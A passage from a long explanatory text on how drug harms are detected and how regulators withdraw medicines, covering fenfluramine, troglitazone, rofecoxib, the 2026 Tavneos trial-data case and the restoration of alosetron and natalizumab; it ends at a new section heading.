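Connolly and colleagues suspected that fenfluramine and phentermine together increased the amount or the effect of serotonin in the blood. Around 2000, other researchers found a more direct explanation. The body converts fenfluramine into norfenfluramine, which activates the serotonin receptor 5-HT2B on heart valve cells. The cells multiply and produce extra tissue, which thickens the valve flaps so that they no longer close properly. Phentermine does not activate this receptor, which helps explain why it could remain on sale. Companies can now test whether a new drug activates the receptor before any patient takes it.

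In 2020 the FDA approved fenfluramine again, this time for Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy. Two years later it approved the drug for Lennox–Gastaut syndrome, another severe childhood epilepsy. The maximum dose is 26 mg a day, less than half the 24 women's average top dose of about 57 mg. The 2020 approval required an echocardiogram before treatment, every six months during it, and once after it ended.

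The drug could still damage heart valves, but its benefit was now much larger. A person who wants to lose weight has little reason to risk that, while a child with Dravet syndrome has frequent seizures that other drugs often fail to control and may die young. Valve damage also develops over months and is visible on a scan, so doctors have a chance to stop the drug in time. The FDA had relied on similar reasoning when it asked doctors to test the livers of patients on troglitazone.

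### Troglitazone and the liver

Troglitazone, the first of a new class of drugs for type 2 diabetes, made the body more sensitive to insulin. It went on sale in the United States as Rezulin in March 1997.

In the North American trials, 2,510 patients took troglitazone, more than the 1,500 that international guidelines expect. Injured liver cells leak the enzyme alanine transaminase (ALT) into the blood. ALT rose to more than three times the upper limit of normal in 1.9% of patients on troglitazone and 0.6% of those on placebo, according to *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*, which reprints part of a revised label. Five patients on the drug had levels more than 30 times the limit.

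None of the 2,510 patients suffered liver failure, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 840. Two patients developed jaundice and recovered, and their cases were more informative. Hy's law, a rule of thumb named after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman, holds that when a drug injures liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one in ten of the affected patients will die or need a transplant. Two such cases in 2,510 patients suggest at least one death or transplant per 12,500 users, or 80 per million. An estimate based on two people is very rough, but it was a reason to expect deaths once the drug was widely used.

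David Graham, a drug-safety specialist at the FDA, told a US Senate committee in 2004 that the trials of troglitazone before its approval had shown "strong evidence of liver toxicity" (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

Spontaneous reports of liver failure arrived within months of troglitazone's launch. Glaxo Wellcome started selling it in Britain in October 1997 and withdrew it that December. In the United States, the FDA and the manufacturer, Parke-Davis, kept it on sale and strengthened the label several times, asking for more frequent liver tests. By March 1998 the FDA was advising a test at the start of treatment and at least monthly after that, according to *Monitor liver enzymes for Rezulin patients* (1998). About 600,000 Americans and 200,000 Japanese had taken the drug by then, and three were known to have died.

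The death toll kept rising. The *Los Angeles Times* attributed 33 deaths from liver failure to troglitazone, and Relias Media's *Drug Warning* reported that count to doctors. Parke-Davis withdrew the drug from the US market in March 2000, after about 1.9 million Americans had taken it and the FDA had received about 90 reports of liver failure.

Those reports amount to one case per 21,000 users. If doctors reported only one serious reaction in ten, as a British estimate suggests, there were about 900 cases, or one per 2,100 users. Graham told the Senate that keeping the drug on sale after the British withdrawal had probably killed or severely injured thousands of Americans. The reports are more consistent with hundreds of cases, unless doctors reported far fewer than one in ten or his total includes many people whose livers recovered.

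### Why the liver tests failed

In a 2001 study, Graham and his colleagues at the FDA used insurance claims to check whether doctors were ordering the tests the label recommended. Even after several rounds of warnings, fewer than half of new patients had a test before starting the drug. By the third month of treatment, fewer than 5% had received every recommended test. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, presented the study as further evidence that such measures do not protect patients.

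The advice was hard for doctors and patients to follow. Patients who felt well had to go to a laboratory for a blood test every month, and someone had to read the result promptly and act on it. The FDA could change the label but could not force anyone to carry out the tests.

Even if every patient had taken the monthly liver tests, the problem would have remained, because the injury could develop too quickly. When Graham's team reviewed the reported cases, they found 19 patients who had gone from normal liver function to irreversible damage within a month. Suppose that ten days pass between the first detectable rise in ALT and the point where the liver can no longer recover. A test every 30 days would fall within those ten days in one case out of three. If only 5% of patients were having the tests, doctors would catch fewer than 2% of cases in time.

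The test was also a poor predictor of liver failure. If 1.9% of users had a raised ALT, as in the trials, that would be 19,000 people in every million, of whom only a few hundred might go on to liver failure. Most doctors who saw a high result would therefore see the patient recover, and a few such cases could easily persuade them that the monthly tests were unnecessary.

The scans for fenfluramine are more likely to work because valve damage usually takes longer to develop, and because specialists give the drug to a small number of severely ill patients whom they already see regularly.

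### The 27 months between the two withdrawals

Troglitazone left the US market 27 months after it left the British one. Slow detection of its harms explains little of this delay. The drug had been in use in Britain for only two months, so the evidence for withdrawing it there came mainly from abroad, and the FDA had access to the same evidence.

The decision was easier in Britain because few patients had started the drug. In the United States hundreds of thousands were taking it, and it had improved some patients' control of their blood sugar. Graham understood that the manufacturer was earning about $2 million a day from it. The FDA hoped that liver tests would let patients keep the benefit while avoiding most of the danger. When it gave up that hope, two drugs of the same class that seemed safer for the liver, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, had been on sale for less than a year.

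Graham argued that many diabetes drugs safer than troglitazone had been available all along, and the FDA's own study showed that monitoring was not working. A regulator could reasonably have kept such a dangerous drug on sale if patients had lacked a good alternative or if monitoring had worked. Of the 1.9 million Americans who took troglitazone, about 1.3 million started after early 1998, by which time Britain had stopped selling it. At one case per 2,100 users, about 600 of those later users would have suffered liver failure.

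### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 promotes inflammation and pain. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block COX-2 but not COX-1. The FDA approved it in 1999.

The early trials gave little sign of danger to the heart. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) noted in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that in eight of them, with 5,435 osteoarthritis patients, rates of heart attacks and other clot-related events were similar on rofecoxib, placebo and older painkillers. But patients in rofecoxib trials were unusually healthy. Those in the comparison groups typically had about 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. At that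 rate, 2,000 patients would have about three heart attacks in a year, and a drug that doubled the risk would add only three more. Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the rate of heart attacks was about eight times as high, and more than 40% of those who took rofecoxib already had cardiovascular disease.

The way rofecoxib works also gave reason for concern. The body uses COX-1 to make thromboxane, which helps blood to clot, and COX-2 to make much of its prostacyclin, which limits clotting. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. Researchers had known since the mid-1990s that rofecoxib reduced prostacyclin.

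The first clear sign came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in November 2000 in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They had randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. They excluded people who needed aspirin and followed half of the patients for nine months or more.

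Rofecoxib halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events compared with naproxen. The article also reported heart attack rates of 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, but described the difference as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on rofecoxib.

The numbers behind those percentages were later disputed. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), all editors of the journal that had published the trial, reported in *Expression of Concern* that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. According to an internal memorandum obtained in litigation, at least two of the article's authors had known of the three cases more than four months before publication. The authors later replied that the heart attacks had happened after a preset cut-off date.

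| VIGOR, about 4,000 patients in each group | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach and upper bowel events | 56 | 121 |
| Those with complications such as severe bleeding | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks behind the published percentages | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks including the three left out | 20 | 4 |

With the three cases included, patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer complicated stomach and bowel events but 16 more heart attacks, a trade-off that a patient could reasonably refuse.

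Restoring the omitted heart attacks also weakened one of the article's reassurances. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of earlier heart disease or stroke suffered 38% of the heart attacks, and that the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant among the other patients. With the missing cases included, the count in this larger group rose from nine against four to twelve against four. These numbers are still too small for certainty, but Curfman and colleagues called the original contrast between the two groups misleading.

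### Could naproxen explain the difference?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less sticky.

But to account for a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Even the fourfold difference in the original article would require 75%. When researchers later pooled 11 studies of people taking naproxen in everyday life, they found about 14% fewer heart attacks, and studies funded by Merck tended to show larger benefits. With a 14% reduction, people taking a harmless drug would have about 1.2 times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, far below the fivefold difference.

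According to Graham, the FDA added heart attack information to the label about 18 months after VIGOR appeared, but did not put it in the warnings section. The change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

One group of researchers later pooled 18 trials of rofecoxib in patients with arthritis or back pain to find out what a regulator who combined the trials would have seen. They added each trial's results from the date they first became available. By the end of 2000, 52 of 20,742 patients had had heart attacks, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that on the comparison treatments (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

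Their conclusion depended heavily on the VIGOR trial, which supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. In the placebo-controlled trials, the risk ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.34 to 3.12). Those trials were too small to show whether rofecoxib was harmless or tripled the risk.

A later analysis avoided the uncertainty about naproxen by using only placebo-controlled trials, including some in other diseases. By December 2000, 21 of these 30 trials were complete, and patients on rofecoxib had died or had clot-related events at 2.18 times the rate of those on placebo, HealthDay reported. The figure fell to 1.35 times with data up to June 2001 and was 1.43 times by September 2004. The early estimate was clearly unstable, but the later ones also showed a higher rate on rofecoxib. By 2001 the FDA had good grounds for a prominent warning and for demanding a trial designed to settle the question.

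### APPROVe, the trial that ended sales

Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether the drug could stop bowel polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from coming back. The trial enrolled 2,586 people who had already had a polyp removed. Bresalier and colleagues assigned 1,287 of them to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo for three years. Committees that did not know who was taking the drug reviewed each possible heart attack, stroke or other clot-related event.

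| Period | Rofecoxib: events per patient-years | Placebo: events per patient-years | Additional events per 1,000 patient-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 46 in 3,059 | 26 in 3,327 | 7.2 (1.9 to 12.5) |
| First 18 months | 22 in 1,656 | 20 in 1,765 | 2.0 (−5.5 to 9.4) |
| Second 18 months | 24 in 1,403 | 6 in 1,561 | 13.3 (5.8 to 20.8) |

Over the whole trial, rofecoxib nearly doubled the rate of these events. The absolute difference was 7.2 per 1,000 patient-years, or about one extra event for every 139 people who took the drug for a year. Because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute the result to naproxen.

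The trial's external safety board and its steering committee recommended stopping it about two months early. On 30 September 2004 Merck announced it was withdrawing rofecoxib worldwide. About 80 million people had taken the drug, and sales had reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

The trial did not establish Merck's claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have reassured the many people who had taken the drug for a few weeks. The confidence interval for the first 18 months is wide enough to include a difference as large as the one over the whole trial. The researchers also divided the trial in half only after seeing the results. The gap widened in the second half mainly because the placebo group's event rate was unusually low. It fell from 11.3 to 3.8 per 1,000 patient-years, while the rate on rofecoxib rose only from 13.3 to 17.1.

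In 2006 the journal published a correction. The researchers had planned a different statistical test from the one that seemed to show a change over time, and the result of the planned test fell short of significance. They withdrew the statement about 18 months. Heart failure and fluid in the lungs, which the committees had not reviewed in the same way, had become more common in the rofecoxib group after only about five months.

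### Graham's estimate and the FDA's objection

Graham had begun studying rofecoxib after VIGOR because millions of people were likely to take the drug, and even a small increase in heart attacks would harm many of them. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation that covered more than six million Californians. His team compared 8,143 people who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar people who had not.

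Graham testified to the Senate that the risk on high-dose rofecoxib was 3.7 times that on its main competitor, celecoxib, and that the risk on the standard dose was 1.5 times that on celecoxib. The high-dose figure was imprecise because, in the published version, only 10 people with heart disease and 8 without were taking that dose.

He also told the senators that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. In the version he published the following year, the range was 88,000 to 140,000. The method was to multiply the amount of use by the increase in risk:

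additional cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6% of them for the high dose. Graham's totals imply about 7.3 million years of use, or 25 days per prescription. He took a relative risk of 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe. He used background rates of 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, the lowest and highest found in studies of people taking similar painkillers.

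| | High dose | Standard dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use | 1.28 million | 6.02 million | 7.3 million |
| Relative risk | 5 | 2 | |
| Additional cases, low background rate | 40,600 | 47,500 | 88,100 |
| Additional cases, high background rate | 63,700 | 74,600 | 138,300 |

Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said at the same hearing that the estimates were "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Graham accused FDA managers of pressing him to soften his conclusions and of blocking publication of his study.

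Graham's method is a normal way to turn a relative risk into a number of cases, so "junk science" is unfair. But the range reflects only the uncertainty in the background rate. The relative risks came from small numbers of heart attacks, 20 against 4 in VIGOR and 21 against 9 in APPROVe. The confidence interval for VIGOR's ratio of 5 runs from 1.7 to 20. The method also assumes the risk begins as soon as someone starts the drug. If it began only after 18 months, most of the additional cases would disappear, because few people took rofecoxib for that long.

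Other methods give lower figures. Graham's team estimated nearly 28,000 additional cases when it used the Kaiser study instead of the trials. If APPROVe's difference of 7.2 events per 1,000 patient-years applied to all 7.3 million years of use, there would have been about 53,000 additional events (plausible range 14,000 to 91,000). That figure includes strokes, but it doesn't account for the high dose's greater risk or the poorer health of ordinary patients.

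The evidence for the number of deaths is weaker still. Graham thought 30 to 40% of the additional patients had probably died, or 26,000 to 56,000 people. But ten people died in each group in APPROVe, and deaths from cardiovascular causes were equally common on both drugs in VIGOR. The trials don't directly support an increase in deaths, but they were too small to rule one out. The drug probably caused tens of thousands of additional heart attacks, though nobody can tell which of the people who had one would have avoided it without the drug.

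Graham incorrectly testified that a Merck trial known as study 090 had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks before the FDA approved rofecoxib. Merck submitted that trial in 2000, the year after approval, so the FDA could not have considered it when approving the drug.

### What detected each harm

| | Fenfluramine | Troglitazone | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the harm is without the drug | Rare in women of that age | Very rare | Common |
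| What revealed it | Case series from two hospitals | Spontaneous reports | Randomised trials |
| Time to US withdrawal | 10 weeks from first publication | 27 months from the British withdrawal | 46 months from publication of VIGOR |

Reporting systems handle rare, severe events such as liver failure well. Reports about troglitazone arrived quickly, and regulators in two countries understood them.

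Valve damage is harder to connect with a drug because it develops slowly and causes breathlessness, which doctors could easily put down to the patient's weight. The doctors who prescribed fen-phen also didn't examine the damaged hearts themselves. The discovery depended on a surgeon who had seen ergotamine damage before and on technicians in Fargo who recognised the same odd shape in patient after patient. If the drug had produced ordinary-looking leaks, it might have stayed on sale for years longer.

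No surgeon or technician could have found the problem with rofecoxib in this way. At the rate in APPROVe, a doctor with 20 patients on the drug would see one extra heart attack or stroke about every seven years.

APPROVe, the trial that revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular danger, was started to study polyps, not heart attacks. Topol (2004) wrote in *Failing the Public Health* that the danger came to light "only by happenstance", but Merck had arranged in advance for independent committees to review cardiovascular events, so the discovery was not pure luck. Topol also wrote that people with any cardiovascular disease could not enter the trial, although about 9% of the participants had a history of it.

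The choice of patients mattered because people with painful arthritis would be unlikely to take a placebo for three years, whereas people who have had a polyp removed usually feel well enough to do so. With only about 1,300 patients in each group, APPROVe needed the full three years to accumulate enough events. At 18 months the count was 22 events against 20, and if the trial had ended then, rofecoxib would probably have stayed on sale.

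## Who withdraws a drug, on what evidence and how quickly

The manufacturers of fenfluramine, troglitazone and rofecoxib all ended sales themselves. The FDA asked for the first two withdrawals but never had to formally order them. Most American withdrawals happen this way. A company that agrees to stop avoids a public fight over whether its product is dangerous, and the regulator doesn't have to prove its case. When a company refuses, as Amgen did in 2026 over the drug Tavneos, the regulator has to use its legal powers, which take much longer.

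### Measures that keep a drug on sale

Regulators usually try milder measures before withdrawing a drug. They can add a reaction to the label's list of side effects or move it to the warnings section. In the United States they can require a boxed warning, a bordered notice at the top of the label for risks of death or serious injury. All these measures rely on doctors to read the label and act on it, and few doctors ordered the monthly liver tests recommended on troglitazone's label.

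Restrictions on use are harder to ignore because they control supply. A regulator can let only registered doctors prescribe a drug, or bar pharmacies from dispensing it until the patient has had a particular test. The FDA set such conditions when it approved fenfluramine again in 2020.

A suspension stops sales while the company or the regulator investigates, and the drug can return if the findings are satisfactory. Revocation ends its licence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, note that regulators can combine these measures or apply them one after another. They also found no well-established criteria for when to withdraw a drug, so two careful regulators can reach different decisions about the same liver failures, as the British and American ones did over troglitazone.

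### What the FDA can order

Until 2007 the FDA could not dictate the wording of a label once a drug was on sale. It could negotiate with the manufacturer or threaten to withdraw the drug, but the threat was hardly credible in a dispute over wording. Negotiation was one reason information about heart attacks took about 18 months to reach rofecoxib's label.

After the rofecoxib affair Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which lets the FDA order a label change. The FDA tells the company what it has learned, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or argue for keeping the old wording. If they can't agree, the FDA can impose its own. The Act also lets the FDA require safety studies after approval and programmes of restricted use, and fine companies that don't comply.

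With these powers the FDA could have told pharmacies not to dispense troglitazone without a recent liver test, though some patients' livers would still have failed between tests.

The Act did much less to speed up withdrawal itself. Under US law, the FDA shall withdraw approval if, for example, new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, substantial evidence that it works is lacking, or the company's application contained an untrue statement of material fact. But the agency must first give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The FDA's proposal to withdraw approval of Tavneos, published in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), gave the company about a month to request a hearing and another four weeks to submit its evidence. If it had missed the first deadline, it would have lost its right to contest the withdrawal. A request must present specific facts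 that are really in dispute, and the FDA commissioner can refuse a hearing if there are none. Otherwise the commissioner decides after the hearing, and the drug stays on sale throughout the whole process.

Withdrawing a drug can take years. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The hearing took place two years later, and the final decision came in April 2023.

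If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the US health secretary can suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary has used this power only once, in 1977, to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood.

### The European route

In the European Union, a safety review usually begins when a national regulator or the European Commission asks for one. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the expert committee that also receives confirmed signals, examines the evidence and recommends anything from a new warning to revoking the drug's authorisation. If it recommends a suspension, it can state what evidence the company would need to provide to end it.

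PRAC makes a recommendation, and other bodies decide whether to act on it. If the drug has a single licence for the whole EU, the recommendation goes to the European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines and then to the Commission, whose decision binds every member state. If national regulators licensed the drug separately, a group of their representatives decides, and the Commission decides only if they disagree. A country that thinks its patients are in urgent danger can suspend a drug on its own territory before the EU finishes its review.

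The company can submit evidence and ask for a re-examination, but it cannot keep the drug on sale for years by demanding an American-style hearing. However, a company that believes the regulator has misread its data has less chance to argue this in public.

### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

The 2016 study by Onakpoya and colleagues is the fullest account of how these powers work in practice. They searched regulators' websites, WHO lists, textbooks and journals for prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of adverse reactions, excluding herbal products and drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. They found 462 products, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, at 18%, and deaths played a part in a quarter of the withdrawals.

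For each product they recorded the best evidence available before the first withdrawal:

| Best evidence available | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised studies that followed patients over time | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports and similar evidence | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from how the drug works, including animal studies | 56 | 12.1% |

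In seven out of ten withdrawals, regulators and companies acted on case reports, which are descriptions of individual patients. Case reports can be strong evidence for rare and severe harms such as liver failure. The table leaves out drugs whose harms nobody detected, and these probably include some that slightly raise the risk of a common illness.

Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s and 64% of those launched in the 1990s. The figure was 35% for products launched from 2000 to 2008, but that is only nine of 26 products.

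Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of those 179 were probably dangerous enough that other countries should have withdrawn them too. Others may have been tolerable drugs that one regulator judged too harshly, and some were probably sold in only a few countries.

African countries withdrew fewer products than countries elsewhere. The study cites a WHO finding that only 4% of African nations had even moderately developed pharmacovigilance systems. Patients benefit little from a European warning if their own country lacks the staff to act on it.

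### How long withdrawal takes

| Median interval | All products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal anywhere | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal anywhere | 18 years | 10 years |

For half of the products, the first withdrawal came between one and 15 years after the first report.

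The first reports came sooner for drugs launched more recently, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. Part of the apparent improvement, however, comes from how drugs entered the study. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if its harm was reported and it was withdrawn within about nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1955 had more than half a century. The recent drugs in the study were therefore bound to have short intervals between launch and first report.

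Among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between the first report of harm and withdrawal did not consistently shorten, even though the same bias should have made it appear to. Drugs whose harms were discovered quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report, so better detection had apparently not led to faster decisions.

But a six-year delay does not mean that anyone was negligent for all that time. The delay is counted from the first published report, whose importance is clear only in hindsight. At the time, it may have been one doctor's suspicion about one patient, among thousands of similar reports that came to nothing.

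Delay is harder to justify when patients have died. In a 2015 study, Onakpoya and colleagues examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Case reports were the main evidence for withdrawing 79 of them. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn from at least one market within a year of the first reported death and 12 within the second year. The other 38 (47%) took more than two years. Sixteen drugs remained on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

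Some of the longest delays involved overdoses. Withdrawal took 13 years on average when patients had died after an overdose, compared with four years when they had died at normal doses. Regulators may have blamed overdose deaths on misuse rather than on the drug. The first reported death from phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy drug, was in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985.

Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that some deaths were avoidable and want regulators to consider suspending a drug early while they investigate. That is a sensible default for a new sleeping pill, because patients can take something else in the meantime. It is harder to apply to a drug such as Tavneos, which is for a dangerous disease with few other treatments.

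### Tavneos and the nine patients

Tavneos is the brand name of avacopan, which treats two rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys and lungs. Doctors normally treat these diseases with drugs that suppress the immune system and with steroids, which many patients tolerate badly. The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021 as an addition to standard treatment, based on a single trial, ADVOCATE.

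The trial assigned 331 patients to avacopan or the steroid prednisone, on top of other drugs. The FDA had told the developer, ChemoCentryx, that it would consider approval only if more patients were in sustained remission after a year on avacopan than on prednisone. According to the Federal Register notice, the company's contractor checked and locked the data on 5 November 2019, then revealed which patients had taken which drug. The p-value was 0.1025, meaning that if avacopan were no better than prednisone, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about one time in ten. The trial's limit for this probability was one in 20.

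Two senior ChemoCentryx employees who could see the treatment assignments then searched for patients whose results might change. They picked nine, six on avacopan and three on prednisone, and had a consultant calculate whether the expected changes would make the trial's result statistically significant. They would. An expert who did not know which drug each patient had taken then reassessed the nine and reclassified five avacopan patients as being in sustained remission. The p-value fell to 0.0132, and ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only this second analysis.

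Five patients make up about 3% of the avacopan group, so the reassessment accounts for roughly three of the 12.5 percentage points by which avacopan appeared to beat prednisone.

Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts to the FDA but argued that the reassessments had corrected mistakes. That may be true of some, since one patient's original result was a data-entry error. But correcting mistakes in only one direction biases a result even if every correction is right. The search concentrated on patients whom the trial had classed as not in remission, so it could not find anyone wrongly classed as in remission. The three prednisone patients also could not have counted as sustained remissions, whatever the expert decided.

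This came to light through a shareholder fraud suit against ChemoCentryx, not through pharmacovigilance. In May 2025 an expert witness for the shareholders described the two analyses in a report to the court. The FDA asked Amgen for an explanation that July. Early in 2026 it asked the company to withdraw the drug voluntarily. Amgen did not, and in April the FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal.

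The proposal also described liver injuries. By October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused, though it rated only four as probable. Fifty-four patients went to hospital and eight died. In seven cases a biopsy confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the ducts that drain the liver disappear.

These cases alone might not have ended the drug's sale. The FDA knew about the danger to the liver when it approved Tavneos, and a drug that keeps people with a life-threatening disease in remission could be worth some serious injuries. The FDA argues that without a reliable trial, nobody has shown a benefit to weigh against those injuries. It had also required a safety study after approval, using a power it gained in 2007, but the study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients, according to the company's latest annual report.

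A failed trial doesn't prove a drug is useless. The original analysis may have reflected a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm, and some patients and doctors believe the drug works for them. Amgen (2026) maintains that Tavneos is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company requested a hearing on 1 June and submitted supporting material on 23 July.

The FDA replies that further analysis of the same data can't settle the matter, because each new analysis raises the chance of a false positive. It also warns that if Tavneos stayed on sale while Amgen tried again, other companies would have a reason to deceive the agency. This second point is a strong argument for revoking the approval, but it concerns future applicants more than patients now taking the drug.

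### One drug, four regulators

The European Union moved faster. It revoked Tavneos's authorisation in early August 2026, and a week later its regulators described "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). The *New England Journal of Medicine* had already retracted the article on the trial in June.

The British and Canadian regulators treated new and existing patients differently. From 1 September, Britain's MHRA (2026) stopped new patients from starting the drug, but it allowed existing patients six more months of supply so that their doctors could find alternatives. It told patients not to stop taking the drug without speaking to a specialist. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* describes a similar plan. In the terms used earlier for ibuprofen, both regulators stopped supply to new users at once and deliberately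 ended exposure more slowly.

| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Revoked the authorisation in August |
| United Kingdom | Supplies existing patients only; plans to revoke on 1 March 2027 |
| Canada | Supplies existing patients only, until 22 May 2027 |
| United States | Has announced no final decision; the drug is still on sale |

Patients' groups had to plan for several outcomes. Before the British decision, the charity Vasculitis UK was working with the health service on guidance for doctors in case the drug became unavailable, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*.

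Tavneos stays on the US market until Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal, according to FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*. On 1 December 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the agency again had an acting commissioner and that some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

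Amgen sold $143 million of Tavneos in the United States between April and June 2026, the quarter in which the FDA proposed to withdraw it. Worldwide sales were 36% higher than a year earlier, which Amgen attributed to greater volume. Much of that growth may have come before the proposal, but the proposal did not stop sales of the drug.

Two other withdrawals in 2026 met less resistance. In one, Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat, a drug for a type of lymphoma and a rare sarcoma, after patients in a trial developed new blood cancers. The FDA had approved the drug on early evidence while trials continued. Ipsen accepted the finding and withdrew the drug voluntarily, so the FDA did not need to hold a hearing.

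The European Medicines Agency's safety committee, PRAC, recommended withdrawing levamisole, a treatment for intestinal worms, because in rare cases it can damage the brain's white matter. Worm infections are usually mild and other drugs treat them well, so even a very small risk of brain damage was too high. With Tavneos, by contrast, Amgen disputes the evidence and patients have few alternatives.

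### The case against withdrawing quickly

A regulator that acts on the first alarming reports will sometimes remove a good drug. Companies lose revenue and the public may lose confidence in medicines, but the most serious harm is to patients who were doing well on the drug, some of whom have already tried everything else.

Regulators can also change their minds when the evidence is weak. Metamizole, a painkiller, can in rare cases destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Sweden withdrew it in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. The disagreement is partly about how often the reaction happens, which case reports cannot establish.

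Restrictions can sometimes replace withdrawal, as they did with alosetron. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. In one large trial, 41% of women on alosetron had adequate relief in all three months, compared with 29% on a placebo. But in some users the drug reduced the blood supply to the bowel or caused severe constipation. By November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, including three deaths, and the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug.

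Irritable bowel syndrome isn't fatal, but after alosetron was withdrawn, thousands of patients wrote to the FDA, some saying they could not leave home without the drug. In 2002 the agency allowed it back at a lower starting dose, only for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to other treatments, and with a form in which patient and doctor acknowledged the risks. In trials, about three of every 1,000 women who took alosetron for six months developed a bowel injury. A woman with mild symptoms should probably refuse that risk, but someone whose illness keeps her at home may reasonably accept it.

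Natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug, had a larger benefit but was also more dangerous. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers suspended sales because patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills or disables. Investigators then re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and confirmed three cases of PML, or about one in 1,000. Two of the three patients died.

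In the main placebo-controlled trial, 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% on placebo had a lasting increase in disability within two years. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 120 avoided such an increase and one developed PML. In March 2006 patients told an FDA advisory committee that they wanted to decide for themselves whether to take the risk, and the committee voted unanimously for the drug's return. Sales resumed that summer under a programme that registers every patient and requires a check for symptoms before each monthly infusion.

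The risk turned out to be greater than the investigators had estimated. By early 2012 doctors had confirmed 212 cases of PML among nearly 100,000 people treated, or about two in 1,000. By studying those patients, researchers had also learned who was most at risk. For patients who carried antibodies to the virus and had taken certain earlier treatments, the risk was above one in 100 after two years on the drug. A blood test for the antibodies now identifies patients whose risk is below about one in 10,000.

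## Harms and medical products that withdrawal cannot reverse

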